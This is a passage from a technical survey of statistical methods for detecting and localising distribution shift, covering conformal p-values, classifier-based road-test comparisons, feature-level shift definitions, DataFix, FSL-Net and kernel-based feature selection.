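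In a stream of 500 images, half from each period, about 184 are out of bag, 92 from each period. Suppose the classifier gives one of these, a later image, a 3 per cent probability of "before", and just one of the 92 earlier images has a probability of 3 per cent or less. The p-value for "before" is then (1 + 1)/(1 + 92), or 0.022. For "after", the image's score is 97 per cent. If 80 of the other 91 later images score no higher, that p-value is 81/92, or 0.88. The method keeps 0.022. If most of the other rounds give similar values, the median is also about 0.02.

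This method improves on testing groups by comparing each image with all 92 calibration images from a period, whereas a group in the earlier example had only 25 images in total. Calibration uses a single number per image, so it needs less data and leaves more for training. The method also works with classifiers that do not divide the data into groups, such as neural networks.

### What the minimum and the median do to the error rate

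If an image's final p-value is below α, Hinder and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the image is unshifted. Using either the minimum or the median can raise the false-alarm rate above α.

An unshifted image could come from either period, so each of its two p-values has about a 5 per cent chance of being below 0.05. The classifier's two probabilities add up to 1, so they are unlikely to both be unusually low for the same image. The two chances therefore add, and the smaller p-value is below 0.05 about 10 per cent of the time. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) gives the general rule that multiplying the smallest of K p-values by K produces a valid p-value. Here K is 2.

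Shifted images in the calibration set can raise the false-alarm rate further. If a fifth of the images from each period are shifted and the classifier gives them the highest scores for their own period, the unshifted images fill the lower four fifths of the ranking. The lowest 5 per cent of the ranking then contains 6.25 per cent of the unshifted images, and the false-alarm rate of the minimum rises to 12.5 per cent. The effect is negligible when few images are shifted.

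Taking the median is the same as a majority vote, because the median is below α when more than half of the rounds reject. A vote among tests with a false-alarm rate of α can have a rate of up to 2α. In the worst case, just over half of the rounds reject together whenever any do, which can happen with probability almost 2α without any single round exceeding α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves the equivalent result for prediction sets, that a majority vote over sets with 95 per cent coverage guarantees only 90 per cent. Vovk and Wang therefore multiply the median by 2. Mattner (2010), in *Combining individually valid and conditionally i.i.d. P-variables*, found that the smallest valid correction for many rounds is still close to doubling even when the rounds are random resamples of the same data, as they are here.

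In practice, the median probably lowers the error rate. If the rank of an unshifted image changes at random from one round to the next, its smaller p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the median over 37 rounds is close to 0.25, so false alarms are very rare. If the rank hardly changes, the median performs about the same as a single round. Voting also reduces the effect of chance in a random split. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (2024) explains this use, though its main aim is to combine prediction or confidence sets from different sources into one.

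A guarantee must cover the worst case, so it needs both factors. To keep the false-alarm rate for each image at 5 per cent, the analyst should reject only if the final p-value is below 0.0125. With 92 calibration images per period, the smallest possible p-value is 1/93, or 0.011, just below the threshold. With 60 images per period, only about 22 from each are out of bag and available for calibration. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/23, or 0.043, so no image could be significant, even before correcting for testing 120 images.

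### Results on three image datasets

The team tested the conformal method on three image datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and NINCO contains photographs of objects that are not in the standard ImageNet classes. Fish-Head is the benchmark in which only the direction of the tench changes. The team made it from ten ImageNet classes and sorted the tench photographs by hand. They used raw pixels for Fashion-MNIST, and for NINCO and Fish-Head they used a pretrained network, DINOv2, to convert each image into a list of numbers.

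Each experiment had 500 runs, scored by ROC-AUC. The methods compared were the kdq-tree, LDD-DIS and two versions of model-based localisation, one using decision trees with a permutation test and the other using a random forest without a formal test.

| Dataset | Images | Shifted images in total | Best method | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 × 60 | 10 | Conformal, neural network | Conformal with decision trees did rather poorly |
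| NINCO | 2 × 60 | 10 | Conformal, neural network | Conformal with decision trees beat the permutation test with decision trees |
| Fish-Head | 2 × 250 | 98 | Conformal, decision trees | The permutation test with decision trees beat both the conformal neural network and the random forest |

A conformal method performed best each time, but the best classifier to use within it varied, and an analyst with unlabelled data would not know which to pick. The neural network's results levelled off after about 30 rounds, while decision trees needed more than 300. With 5,000 rounds, the trees reached a median ROC-AUC of about 0.90 on Fish-Head.

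The ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the p-values. Multiplying them all by four would leave every result unchanged, so these experiments provide no evidence about the false-alarm rate. Shifted images were also fairly common, making up 8 per cent of the images in the first two datasets and 20 per cent in Fish-Head. Hinder and colleagues leave very few shifted samples to future work.

The method may also miss a rare shift that overlaps the background, even with a perfect classifier. In the worked example, such a classifier would give every point in the small region a probability of 0.222 for "reference", lower than anywhere else. Only the reference points in the same region, 100 of every 50,000, would have calibration scores this low, so the p-value would be about 0.002. Among 100,000 unchanged points, about 200 would have a "reference" p-value this small by chance, so the points in the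 region would not be significant after a correction for multiple tests. By contrast, EagleEye gives the centre of the region a score of 76, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻³³ at a single neighbourhood size.

The conformal p-value measures how rare it is for a reference point to look like this one, while EagleEye measures whether there are too many comparison points nearby. The two can give very different results. If the region were ten times as large, with 3,500 comparison points and 1,000 reference points, the evidence for a shift would be much stronger, but the conformal p-value would rise to 0.02. Conformal p-values are better suited to cases such as Fish-Head, where the shifted images do not overlap the others.

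### Road tests and the cost of a global alarm

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a classifier with nearest neighbours to find the traffic situations that became more or less common between two test periods. Reweighting the results is then meant to keep one version of a self-driving system from looking better than another just because it met easier traffic.

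The team first use a neural network to convert each road segment, 10 to 15 seconds long in their main dataset, into 64 numbers. They train the network to reconstruct the vehicles' movements from these numbers, so that similar situations get similar numbers. They then train a classifier to tell the two periods apart. The classifier's advantage, γ, is its accuracy on held-out data minus one half. To allow for chance, the team use a lower confidence bound on γ, and localise the shift only if this bound is between 0.01 and 0.1. They treat a value below 0.01 as no detectable shift, and a value above 0.1 as a change so widespread that individual regions would mean little.

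The local step averages the classifier's output over the k nearest neighbours of each held-out point and uses these averages to rank candidate regions by the size of the difference. The p-values come from the period labels. If the two periods are equally common around a point, the number of neighbours from the later period should behave like the number of heads in k coin tosses. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, then selects the significant points. The significance test therefore relies on neighbour counts, and the classifier is used mainly to rank regions and to decide whether to look for local differences at all. The method can also discard neighbourhoods that come almost entirely from one period, because they contain too little data from the other period to compute a weight. With this setting, it would leave out a completely new kind of traffic situation.

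Lu and colleagues checked the method on one-dimensional data with 20,000 points per sample, where 10 per cent of the comparison sample came from a narrow bump. The classifier's accuracy was 53.1 per cent, against a maximum of about 55, and the local step found the bump. On real road tests from different weeks, the accuracy was about 53 per cent. The regions it found were easy to interpret and included more U-turns in one week, more large vehicles cutting in during another, and temporary roadworks. Between different cities or districts, the accuracy was 66.5 per cent, above the method's upper limit, so the method reported a global shift and stopped.

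The local results depended heavily on the learned representation. When the team changed it from 64 numbers to 10 or 128, or added a common form of regularisation, the classifier still detected a shift in each case, with 54 to 56 per cent accuracy. But the version with 10 numbers gave fragmented regions that hardly overlapped the original ones, and the other two found no regions. Nobody knows the true regions in these data, so the comparison cannot establish that 64 is right.

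The local test runs only if the global test raises an alarm. No classifier can have an advantage above ε/2, so when the shift fraction is below 2 per cent, the advantage can reach the lower limit of 0.01 only by chance. More data does not help, because the limit is on the size of the shift and not on its statistical significance. The confidence bound raises the requirement further. With 20,000 held-out points and a 95 per cent bound, the accuracy has to be about 51.6 per cent, which takes a shift fraction of at least 3.2 per cent even with the best possible classifier. In the worked example the best possible accuracy is 50.25 per cent, so the method would stop before the local test, although the region is nearly 12 standard deviations from what chance would give.

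The alarm saves computation by skipping the search for regions when there is probably nothing to find. But the local tests already correct for false findings, so an analyst looking for rare shifts could run them regardless of the global result. The analyst could also ignore the upper limit, since a new cluster of accidents would still be worth finding in a city where the traffic differs in every other way.

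How much a missed shift matters to the team depends on the measure they want to correct. A shift that affects 0.5 per cent of road segments can change the share of segments with some event by at most half a percentage point, which is negligible for a common event. But in one of their datasets, the event of interest, a moment of uncomfortable driving, occurred in only 1.1 per cent of segments. If it occurred in every shifted segment, the rate would rise to 1.6 per cent, an increase of almost half, without setting off the global alarm.

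## Finding the features that changed

An engineer with a list of flagged samples still has to work out which measurements to check. The simplest approach is to compare each feature's distribution in the two datasets, but this can identify the wrong features, or none, when features depend on each other.

### Definitions of a changed feature

Researchers define a changed feature in three ways. Under the marginal definition, a feature has changed if its own distribution, ignoring all other features, differs between the datasets. Under the conditional definition, a feature has changed if its distribution given the values of all other features differs between the datasets. Under the smallest-set definition, a feature has changed if it belongs to the smallest group of features that accounts for the whole difference between the datasets.

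Suppose X1 is the temperature of a room, recorded by an accurate instrument, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in suitable units. X2 is the reading of a less accurate thermometer, which equals X1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The room then warms by one unit. Both marginal distributions shift, X1 by 1 standard deviation and X2 by 0.89. The thermometer works as before, so the distribution of X2 given X1 is unchanged, but the distribution of X1 given X2 is different. Among points where the thermometer reads 1, the average temperature is 0.8 in the reference sample and 1.0 in the comparison sample. The conditional definition therefore marks only X1 as changed.

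Suppose two vibration sensors each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation flips from 0.9 to −0.9. Neither marginal distribution changes, so separate tests on the two sensors would not detect the shift. Both conditional distributions change, because when one sensor reads 1, the other averages 0.9 before the flip and −0.9 after it. A classifier that uses both features could identify the dataset of about 86 per cent of points. The shift is in the relation between the sensors and can't be attributed to either one alone, since reversed wiring on either would produce the same data.

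The smallest-set definition has two versions, which can give opposite answers. The first is the smallest set of features that accounts for the whole shift, so that once those are known, the remaining features add no information about which dataset a point came from. The second is the smallest set whose removal makes the two datasets' distributions identical. The table includes two more cases.

| Change | Marginal | Conditional | Smallest set that carries the shift | Smallest set whose removal ends it |
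|---|---|---|---|---|
| The room warms and the thermometer follows | X1, X2 | X1 | X1 | X1, X2 |
| The correlation flips from 0.9 to −0.9 | none | X1, X2 | X1, X2 | either one |
| The thermometer gains a constant error | X2 | X1, X2 | X1, X2 | X2 |
| X2 is an exact copy of X1, and the mean moves | X1, X2 | none | either one | X1, X2 |

In the faulty thermometer example, the conditional definition also marks the accurate instrument, although nothing happened to it. When the thermometer starts to read one unit too high, the average temperature among points where it reads 1 falls from 0.8 to 0. Removal gives the right answer here, but in the warmer room example it marks a thermometer that works correctly.

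These definitions all concern the inputs. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) addresses the separate problem of finding which features account for a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answers.

### Strongly and weakly relevant features

*Feature Selection for Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder and Hammer, 2023) proposes a broader definition of a drifting feature that covers both the marginal and the conditional one. It defines the drift intensity of a set of features F as the mutual information between the values of F and the time T at which a point arrived. This measures how much F helps to work out when the point arrived, and it is zero if the distribution of F never changes. A feature is drifting if adding it to some set F raises the drift intensity.

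They prove that this is the same as a change in the feature's distribution given some set F of other features. If F is empty, this is the marginal definition, and if F contains all other features, it is the conditional one. For some features, the distribution changes only when F contains some but not all of the others. Suppose we add a third feature, X3, equal to X2 plus noise, to the flipped-correlation example. The distribution of X3 does not change, either on its own or given both X1 and X2. But it does change given X1 alone, so X3 is drifting.

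A year later, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, in *On the Fine Structure of Drifting Features*, divided drifting features into two groups, using terms from feature selection. A feature is strongly relevant if it adds information about T even when all the other features are known. It is weakly relevant if it adds information only to some smaller set of them. In the warming room, the temperature is strongly relevant and the thermometer weakly relevant. They call a set of features drift-inducing if the remaining features add no information about T to it. The remaining features are then said to drift faithfully, meaning that their drift follows that of the set.

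A feature is strongly relevant exactly when it has changed under the conditional definition. Hinder and colleagues prove that these features also form the unique smallest drift-inducing set if every combination of feature values is possible. Two of the table's columns therefore agree in every row except the last, where the condition fails because X2 always equals X1.

Despite its name, the drift-inducing set can include features to which nothing happened, as the faulty thermometer shows. Many such cases occur in the team's simulations, which used random networks of 35 features. Each feature is a weighted sum of some earlier ones plus noise, and the team added an offset to between one and five features halfway through. The drift-inducing set consists of the features with an offset and the features that feed directly into them.

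They then trained extremely randomised trees, a relative of the random forest, to predict T from 500 points and ranked the features by importance. In the sparsest networks with one offset, the median ROC-AUC for finding the drift-inducing set was 0.59 with the trees' built-in importance scores. Permutation importance, which measures how much worse the model performs when one feature is shuffled, scored 0.81. Boruta, which compares each feature's importance with that of shuffled copies, scored 0.99. In the densest networks with five offsets, no method scored above 0.62. Boruta was better at finding the features that had received an offset, with a median of 0.80 even in that hardest setting. Finding every drifting feature, including the weakly relevant ones, was difficult in every setting, with medians between 0.41 and 0.79.

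Dropping the unchanged features also helps a global test. Hinder and Hammer added up to 250 pure-noise features to samples of 250 points and measured how well the p-values of an MMD test separated samples with drift from samples without it. On weather data, adding 250 noise features lowered the ROC-AUC with all features from 0.68 to 0.52, which is close to chance. With only the most important feature, it fell from 0.91 to 0.89. Separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on each feature were much less affected, with the ROC-AUC for all features falling from 0.96 to 0.91. These results don't show how often false alarms occur, and the false-alarm rate can rise if an analyst selects features and tests them on the same points.

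### Testing each feature given the others

Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Feature Shift Detection*, built a test from the conditional definition. They considered an attacker who takes over a sensor and replays its readings from an earlier day. The replayed readings have the right marginal distribution, but they are no longer consistent with the other sensors' readings.

For each feature j, the null hypothesis is that its distribution conditional on the other features is the same in both datasets. The test statistic is the average distance between the two conditional distributions. To estimate it directly, an analyst could pick a point, find its nearest neighbours in each dataset using all features except j, and use a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to compare the two sets of neighbours on feature j. This is slow, and with many features the nearest neighbours may be too far away to be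 useful.

The faster method uses the score, which here means the gradient of the log density. The joint density splits into two factors:

log p(x) = log p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) + log p(x₋ⱼ)

where x₋ⱼ stands for all features except j. The last term does not depend on xⱼ, so it vanishes when we differentiate with respect to xⱼ. The slope of the joint log density along feature j is therefore also the slope of the conditional log density. The statistic for feature j is

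γⱼ = average of [∂ log p(x)/∂xⱼ − ∂ log q(x)/∂xⱼ]²

over points from both datasets. The bracket is, apart from its sign, the slope of the log density ratio along feature j. One calculation of the gradient gives the statistics for all features together.

In the warming room, the log density ratio is X1 − 0.5, which has slope 1 along X1 and 0 along X2, so the statistic identifies temperature as the feature that changed. For the flipped correlation, the log ratio is about −9.5 × X1 × X2, and γ is about 90 for both sensors. With the faulty thermometer, γ is 16 for both features, so it can't be used to tell which instrument is faulty. Kulinski and colleagues acknowledge that with two sensors and no prior knowledge, it would be impossible to tell which one an attacker had compromised. In a larger network, the compromised sensor usually has the largest γ because its links to all its neighbours break,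 while each neighbour loses only one link.

To set a threshold, the procedure pools the two datasets, draws many pairs of samples from the pool, and recomputes γ for each pair. It raises an alarm if any feature is significant after a Bonferroni correction. It then reports the feature with the largest γ, or the k largest if the analyst supplies k. The significance level applies only to the alarm, so the reported features come with no guarantee.

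The team simulated 25 sensors linked in four kinds of network, and attacked one sensor by shuffling its column. They varied the mutual information between a sensor and the others. At 0.2, the other sensors explain about 33 per cent of the sensor's variance on the scale of the underlying normal variables, and at 0.01 they explain 2 per cent. A result counted as correct only if the method raised an alarm and named the right sensor. Precision is the share of reported findings that were correct, and recall is the share of attacks that the method found. The table gives precision, then recall, at each level of mutual information from 0.2 down to 0.01.

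| Method | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a Gaussian model | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.55 | 0.61 / 0.13 | 0.044 |
| KS with a Gaussian model | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.73 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.58 / 0.10 | 1.408 |
| KS with nearest neighbours | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.70 | 0.56 / 0.52 | 0.48 / 0.36 | 2.246 |
| KS on each feature separately | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.00 | 0.25 / 0.00 | 0.25 / 0.00 | 0.200 |

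Testing each sensor separately could not detect the attacks, because shuffling a column leaves its marginal distribution unchanged. The score method did best when the sensors were closely related. At the weakest dependence it missed most attacks. The nearest-neighbour version found more of them, but over half of its reports were wrong. With three attacked sensors, precision and recall fell to 0.71 and 0.78 in a fully connected network with mutual information of 0.2, and to 0.44 and 0.50 in a random network, even though the method was given the number of attacked sensors.

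Real gas-sensor readings drift naturally over time, and the standard threshold raised an alarm in every trial, attacked or not. A second version set the threshold from earlier stretches of clean data and used a neural density model. With the rows shuffled to remove the dependence on time, it identified the attacked sensor with 69 per cent precision and 70 per cent recall. With the rows in their original order, recall was 2 per cent because the natural drift hid the attacks.

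### DataFix

DataFix, from *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2023), works in rounds to find a group of features whose removal makes the two datasets indistinguishable. It assumes that fewer than half of the features have changed.

1. Train a random forest to predict which dataset each point came from, using 80 per cent of the data, and measure its balanced accuracy on the rest. Repeat for five different splits. The estimated total variation distance D is twice the average balanced accuracy minus 1.
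2. Rank the features by Gini importance, which adds up how much the cuts on each feature reduce the mixing of the two labels, and scale the scores to add up to 1.
3. Starting at the top, mark features until their scores add up to τD, where τ is a constant tuned on simulated data. Keep only marked features whose score is above 1/d, where d is the number of features left.
4. Delete these features from both datasets and start again.

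The loop ends when D falls to 0.02, when half of the features have been deleted, or when a round deletes nothing. The last rounds may have deleted unchanged features, so DataFix then plots D against the number of deleted features and keeps only the deletions up to the point where the curve flattens.

In each round, DataFix removes the top features that together hold a share τD of the importance, so it removes many features while the datasets are easy to tell apart and few when they are nearly the same. If τ is 0.1, this share is 10 per cent when D is 1 and 2 per cent when D is 0.2. A larger τ saves time but wrongly removes more unchanged features.

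Working in rounds also finds features that a single forest might miss. In the warming room, one forest would rely mostly on X1. After DataFix removes X1, the next forest has to use X2, so DataFix removes that too, as the removal definition requires. If the correlation flips, the two sensors have about the same importance, and which one DataFix removes first is random.

The benchmark used 12 datasets with 8 to 198,473 features, and between 1,444 and 70,000 rows. Barrabés and colleagues split each dataset into two random halves and corrupted 5, 10 or 25 per cent of the features in one half. They used ten types of corruption:

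- Four change the feature's values outright, by replacing them with random numbers, subtracting them from 1, rounding them to 0 or 1, or passing them through a neural network.
- One adds a small constant with a random sign, which leaves the mean almost the same, and another flips categorical values with a given probability.
- Two shuffle the values across rows. One shuffles each feature separately, which destroys all correlations between the shuffled features. The other shuffles the corrupted features together, which breaks only their link with the rest.
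- Two replace the feature with a nearest-neighbour prediction, one for continuous and one for categorical features.

The experiments compared methods by their F-1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If 16 features have changed and a method flags ten, eight of them correctly, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F-1 score is 0.62. DataFix had the highest scores overall and for every type of corruption except the nearest-neighbour prediction of categories. It outperformed the conditional tests of Kulinski and colleagues even when those tests were given the true number of corrupted features. Methods that examine features one at a time failed completely on both types of shuffling.

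Shuffling the corrupted features together is the hardest case in theory. The corrupted features keep their joint distribution, and so do the intact ones, so a classifier can detect the shift only by using features from both groups. If the two groups were the same size, there would be no way to tell which one had changed. DataFix still did well on this corruption in the real datasets, but it did poorly on the matching simulated dataset and on two other simulated datasets where only correlations changed.

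The list of altered features is a convenient ground truth, but it doesn't always match the definition. If two features are related only to each other and the experimenters shuffle both, removing either one ends the shift, yet the list contains both. If they instead replace a feature with a nearest-neighbour prediction, the prediction may be so accurate that the feature hardly changes.

Every pair of datasets in the benchmark contains a shift, so the scores do not measure how often DataFix flags features when nothing has changed. With 1,444 rows and no shift, D would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.026 by chance alone, so it would exceed the limit of 0.02 about one time in five.

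### FSL-Net

DataFix trains new forests in every round, and it took up to 13 hours on a dataset of 1,227 medical traits from 31,424 people. *Feature Shift Localization Network* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rounds with one neural network, FSL-Net. The network learns in advance from many simulated shifts, so it can process new datasets without further training. It took two minutes on the medical dataset.

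FSL-Net first summarises each dataset separately. It computes standard statistics for each feature, such as the mean, median, standard deviation and a 100-bin histogram. Two further parts of the network compute learned summaries, which combine the values of several features within each row before averaging over all rows, so the network can detect a change in correlation. FSL-Net then takes the squared difference between the two datasets' summaries, scaled by the size of the reference summary, and a final part of the network converts it into a probability that each feature has changed. Features with a probability above 0.5 are listed as changed.

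The target is again the smallest set of features whose removal makes the two distributions identical. The team trained the network on 1,350 datasets, most of them public tables. In each training step, they took 1,000 to 10,000 rows and 8 to 256 features from a dataset, split the rows in half, and corrupted up to a quarter of the features in one half. They used eight types of corruption, choosing more often the types the network was handling badly. Training the final version took seven days on one graphics processor.

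The team evaluated FSL-Net on the DataFix benchmark, whose datasets do not appear in its training data. FSL-Net had an average F-1 score of 0.894, similar to DataFix's, and was about 36 times as fast on average. The team also compared the two methods on two sets of images, treating each pixel value as a feature.

| Dataset | FSL-Net F-1 | DataFix F-1 | FSL-Net average time | DataFix average time |
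|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (10,000 images) | 0.957 | 0.891 | 2 minutes | 18 minutes |
| COIL-100 | 0.972 | 0.981 | 29 minutes | 2 hours 55 minutes |

Removing the learned parts of the network lowered its F-1 score considerably. Applying a threshold directly to the differences in the standard statistics gave a score of only 0.307. Feeding the same differences into the final part of the network raised it to 0.710, and adding both learned summaries raised it to 0.889 after three days of training.

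FSL-Net did worse than DataFix when the corruption was a small constant with a random sign or a nearest-neighbour prediction of continuous values. Barrabés and colleagues suggest that a probability threshold below 0.5 might help. FSL-Net handled nearest-neighbour predictions of categories well, which DataFix failed to detect.

The corruptions in training and testing differ, but some are very similar. One training corruption, for example, replaces a feature's values with random draws from its marginal distribution in the reference sample, which has almost the same effect as shuffling the column. The results are therefore stronger evidence that FSL-Net works on new datasets than that it works on new kinds of shift.

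The design also limits which correlations the network can detect. The network handles tables of any width by sliding windows over the columns, and the widest window covers 75 columns. If two features are much further apart than this, their values probably never enter the same calculation within a row, and the network would miss a change confined to their correlation. A corrupted feature that is related to many others is less of a problem, because some of those are likely to be nearby.

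### Feature weights inside a kernel test

MMD uses distances between points, so unchanged features add noise to it. An analyst can reduce the noise by giving each feature a weight. Mitsuzawa, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Variable Selection in Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Interpretable Distribution Comparison*, use the kernel

k(x, y) = exp[−(1/D) Σ a_d² (x_d − y_d)² / γ_d²]

where D is the number of features, a_d is the weight of feature d, and γ_d puts features on a common scale. A feature with a weight of zero has no effect on the test. An optimiser chooses the weights to maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its estimated standard deviation, which is a stand-in for the test's power. The features with large weights are those that best reveal the difference.

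Maximising power alone does not reliably reduce the weights of unchanged features to zero, so the method adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights. A penalty that is too weak keeps unchanged features and one that is too strong removes changed ones, so Mitsuzawa and colleagues try a range of penalties. One version of their method picks the penalty with high estimated power whose selected features also give a low p-value in a permutation test. Another combines the results from all penalties into one importance score per feature. The combined version did best in their simulations, especially with small samples, but takes longer. *Word Sense Detection Leveraging Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2025) uses it to study the meanings of words.

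The paper also defines its own target, the discriminating set, which is what remains after removing the largest group of features that has the same distribution in both datasets and is independent of all the remaining features. This set always exists and is unique. When the correlation flips, it contains both vibration sensors, whereas the removal definition would accept either one. Mitsuzawa and colleagues consider this a flaw in the removal definition, because the discrepancy appears only in the two features together. But an engineer who knows that one of the sensors has failed needs a single sensor as the answer, and the failed one cannot be identified from the data.

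The discriminating set can be very large. If someone shuffles one column in a network of 25 sensors that are all linked, directly or indirectly, the discriminating set contains all 25, because no group of the other sensors is independent of the rest.

The method is also not guaranteed to return this set. In the warming room, the thermometer belongs to the discriminating set but adds no information once the temperature is known, so the penalty would probably reduce its weight to zero or close to it. That would leave only the temperature, which is the smallest set that carries the shift.

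In *Variable Selection for Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, Wang, Dey and Xie (2023) fix the number of features in advance and search for the subset of that size with the largest MMD, adjusted for its variance. They show that the amount of data required depends mainly on the number of selected features rather than the total. But an analyst rarely knows how many features to select.

### Features behind a change found in the same data

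Often the analyst has one long series of measurements and uses an algorithm to find when it changed. The measurements before that point become the reference sample, and those after it become the comparison sample. A standard test on each feature is then invalid, because the algorithm chose the split to make the two samples look different. Even a feature that never changed may appear to differ across the split if its chance fluctuations influenced where the split fell.

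Ouerfelli, Arlot and colleagues (2026), in *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection*, correct for using the same data to find a change and to test which features changed. They consider features that fall into two groups fixed in advance, such as sensors in the north and south of a water network. One solution is to find the change with part of the data and test the features with the rest. They also propose a method that uses all the data. If each estimated change is at most δ steps from the true one, the analyst could run the test for every possible position of the change and of the changes before and after it, up to (2δ + 1)³ combinations. For δ = 10, that is 9,261 tests, or 27 if the analyst considers only every tenth position.

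The method's guarantee on false alarms requires independent observations, a known limit δ on the error, and an algorithm that finds the correct number of changes. The method tests whether the joint distribution of each group has changed, which is the marginal definition applied to groups. If the groups are northern and southern sensors, it can detect a changed correlation among the northern sensors, but not one between a northern and a southern sensor when each group's own distribution stays the same.

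### Why importance scores from one classifier can mislead

Instead of using these methods, an analyst could train one random forest to tell the datasets apart and read off the feature importances. This works well if a few unrelated features change in every row, but badly if only a few rows change or if the changed features are correlated.

In the worked example, the comparison sample has 250 extra points in a small region of a 20-feature space. If the region is defined by three features and covers the same share of the background in each, that share must be about one eighth, because (1/8)³ × 50,000 is about 100, the number of background points per dataset in the region. If a tree's first cut isolates the eighth containing the region along one of these features, the excess of comparison points is only about 2 standard deviations. With about 100,000 places to cut, the best cut on a pure-noise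 feature often exceeds 2.5 standard deviations, and the best cut across several such features usually exceeds 3. The tree will therefore tend to start with a noise feature. A correct second cut, on another of the three features, would raise the excess to about 5 standard deviations, but the tree may never make that cut.

Even if a forest found the region, its importance scores would hardly change. A tree grown until every leaf contains only one label removes all the impurity in the data, about 50,000 on the scale that Gini importance uses. Separating the region from the background accounts for only about 70 of this, or 0.14 per cent. The rest comes from fitting noise, which is spread over all 20 features. On average, the three relevant features would each have an importance of about 5.04 per cent, against 4.99 per cent for the others. Random variation between features could easily hide this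 difference.

DataFix would not start on this example, because it requires an estimated total variation distance above 0.02 and the true distance is at most the shift fraction, 0.005. Its benchmark corrupts the whole comparison sample, and even its most diluted simulations shift one third of the rows. FSL-Net is also trained on corruptions of whole columns, and its summaries average over all rows. The kernel methods select features using a global MMD², which shrinks with the square of the shift fraction.

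Correlated features cause a different problem. If ten features are near-copies and all of them change, each tree can use any of them, so the importance is split among them. An importance of 0.4 for one feature becomes about 0.04 for each of ten, which may be less than the importance of an unrelated feature that changed only slightly. Permutation importance can be even more misleading, because when the analyst shuffles one copy, the forest can still use the other nine, so none of the ten appears to matter.

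Removing features in rounds, as DataFix does, helps with copied features, since the remaining copies gain importance as others are removed. It does not help when only a small fraction of rows has shifted, because every new forest trains on all the rows. An analyst can avoid that dilution by comparing features only where the samples differ, for example by learning feature weights around flagged samples.

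## Shifts confined to few samples and few features at once

Learning feature weights around flagged samples requires flagging the samples first, but they may not stand out until the analyst is using the right features.

Suppose each dataset has 50,000 background points with 20 independent normal features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The comparison sample also has 250 new points. In three features these lie close to the centre of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and in the other 17 they look like the background. If the analyst measures distance in only those three features, a point at the centre of the new cluster has about 63 new points among its 100 nearest neighbours. Together with the comparison sample's background points, about 81 of the 100 come from that sample, more than the 75 required for EagleEye to flag a point. With all 20 features, only one or two of a typical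 new point's 100 nearest neighbours are new, so its score doesn't stand out.

Finding the features first is just as hard. Across the whole comparison sample, the 250 new points lower the variance of each of the three affected features by 0.5 per cent, about half a standard error. An analyst who already knew which points were new would easily see that they vary a tenth as much as the background in those features.

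The data contain enough information to find this cluster, whose centre has an EagleEye score of about 47 in the three right features. An analyst could compute the scores in all 1,140 sets of three features and correct for the search by adding ln 1,140 to the threshold, which raises it from about 14 to 21. Searching all of the roughly one million subsets of the 20 features would raise it only to about 28. The obstacle is computation, because each subset needs its own neighbour search among 100,000 points, and a dataset with 782 features has 79 million sets of three.

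Theory for a related problem also suggests that irrelevant features need not greatly increase the amount of data required. Azizyan, Singh and Wasserman (2013), in *Minimax Theory for High-dimensional Gaussian Mixtures with Sparse Mean Separation*, studied a single dataset of two spherical normal clusters whose centres differ in only a few features. The amount of data needed to learn the clusters depends on the number of relevant features and the distance between the centres, but not on the total number of features. *Detection and Feature Selection in Sparse Mixture Models* (2014) shows that the difficulty of both detecting the clusters and finding their relevant features depends heavily on whether the analyst knows the covariance matrices. With two datasets, a large reference sample provides a good estimate of the background's covariance.

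### Learning feature weights around the flagged points

Springer and Laio start with whatever the full feature space reveals and use it to find the features.

1. Run the pruning procedure in all features, and take the comparison points that it deletes as queries. (To study a gap in the comparison sample, use the deleted reference points instead.)
2. Divide the queries into clusters, and do the remaining steps separately for each cluster.
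3. Give each feature a weight of zero or more, and measure the distance between two points as Σ w_j² (x_j − y_j)², where w_j is the weight of feature j.
4. For each query, divide a total share of 1 among its 100 nearest neighbours, with more going to closer points.
5. Adjust the weights to maximise the average share that goes to points from the queries' own dataset, minus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights.
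6. Rank the features by weight, and choose how many to keep by cross-validation.

The shares replace a count of neighbours because a count changes in jumps, which gives an optimiser no useful gradient for the weights. The share that query i gives to point j is proportional to exp(−D_ij/τ), where D_ij is the weighted distance and τ is a temperature. Training lowers τ from 1 to 0.1, so the shares start spread out and become concentrated on the closest points.

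The penalty applies to the raw weights, but the distances use weights rescaled to sum to the number of features. If the penalty applied to the rescaled weights, it would be constant and have no effect. Without the rescaling, the optimiser could lower the penalty by shrinking every weight by the same factor, which would not change any point's neighbours.

Each training step uses a batch of 200 points, half of them queries, because queries are rare in the full data. All the queries come from the same dataset, so if the two datasets are the same size, about three quarters of each batch comes from that dataset, and a query scores well if its neighbours are other queries. Training therefore gives more weight to features in which the flagged points lie close together, even if reference points are just as common there.

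Cross-validation partly corrects for this because it uses the data in their true proportions. For each candidate number of features m, it keeps the m features with the largest weights and divides the data into five parts. It then finds the 100 nearest neighbours of each query among the points in the other four parts. The score for a query is

s = φ + 0.2(1 − φ)q

where φ is the share of neighbours from the query's own dataset and q is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher if those neighbours are the closest ones. The procedure picks the m with the highest average score. This can shorten the list of features but cannot change their order.

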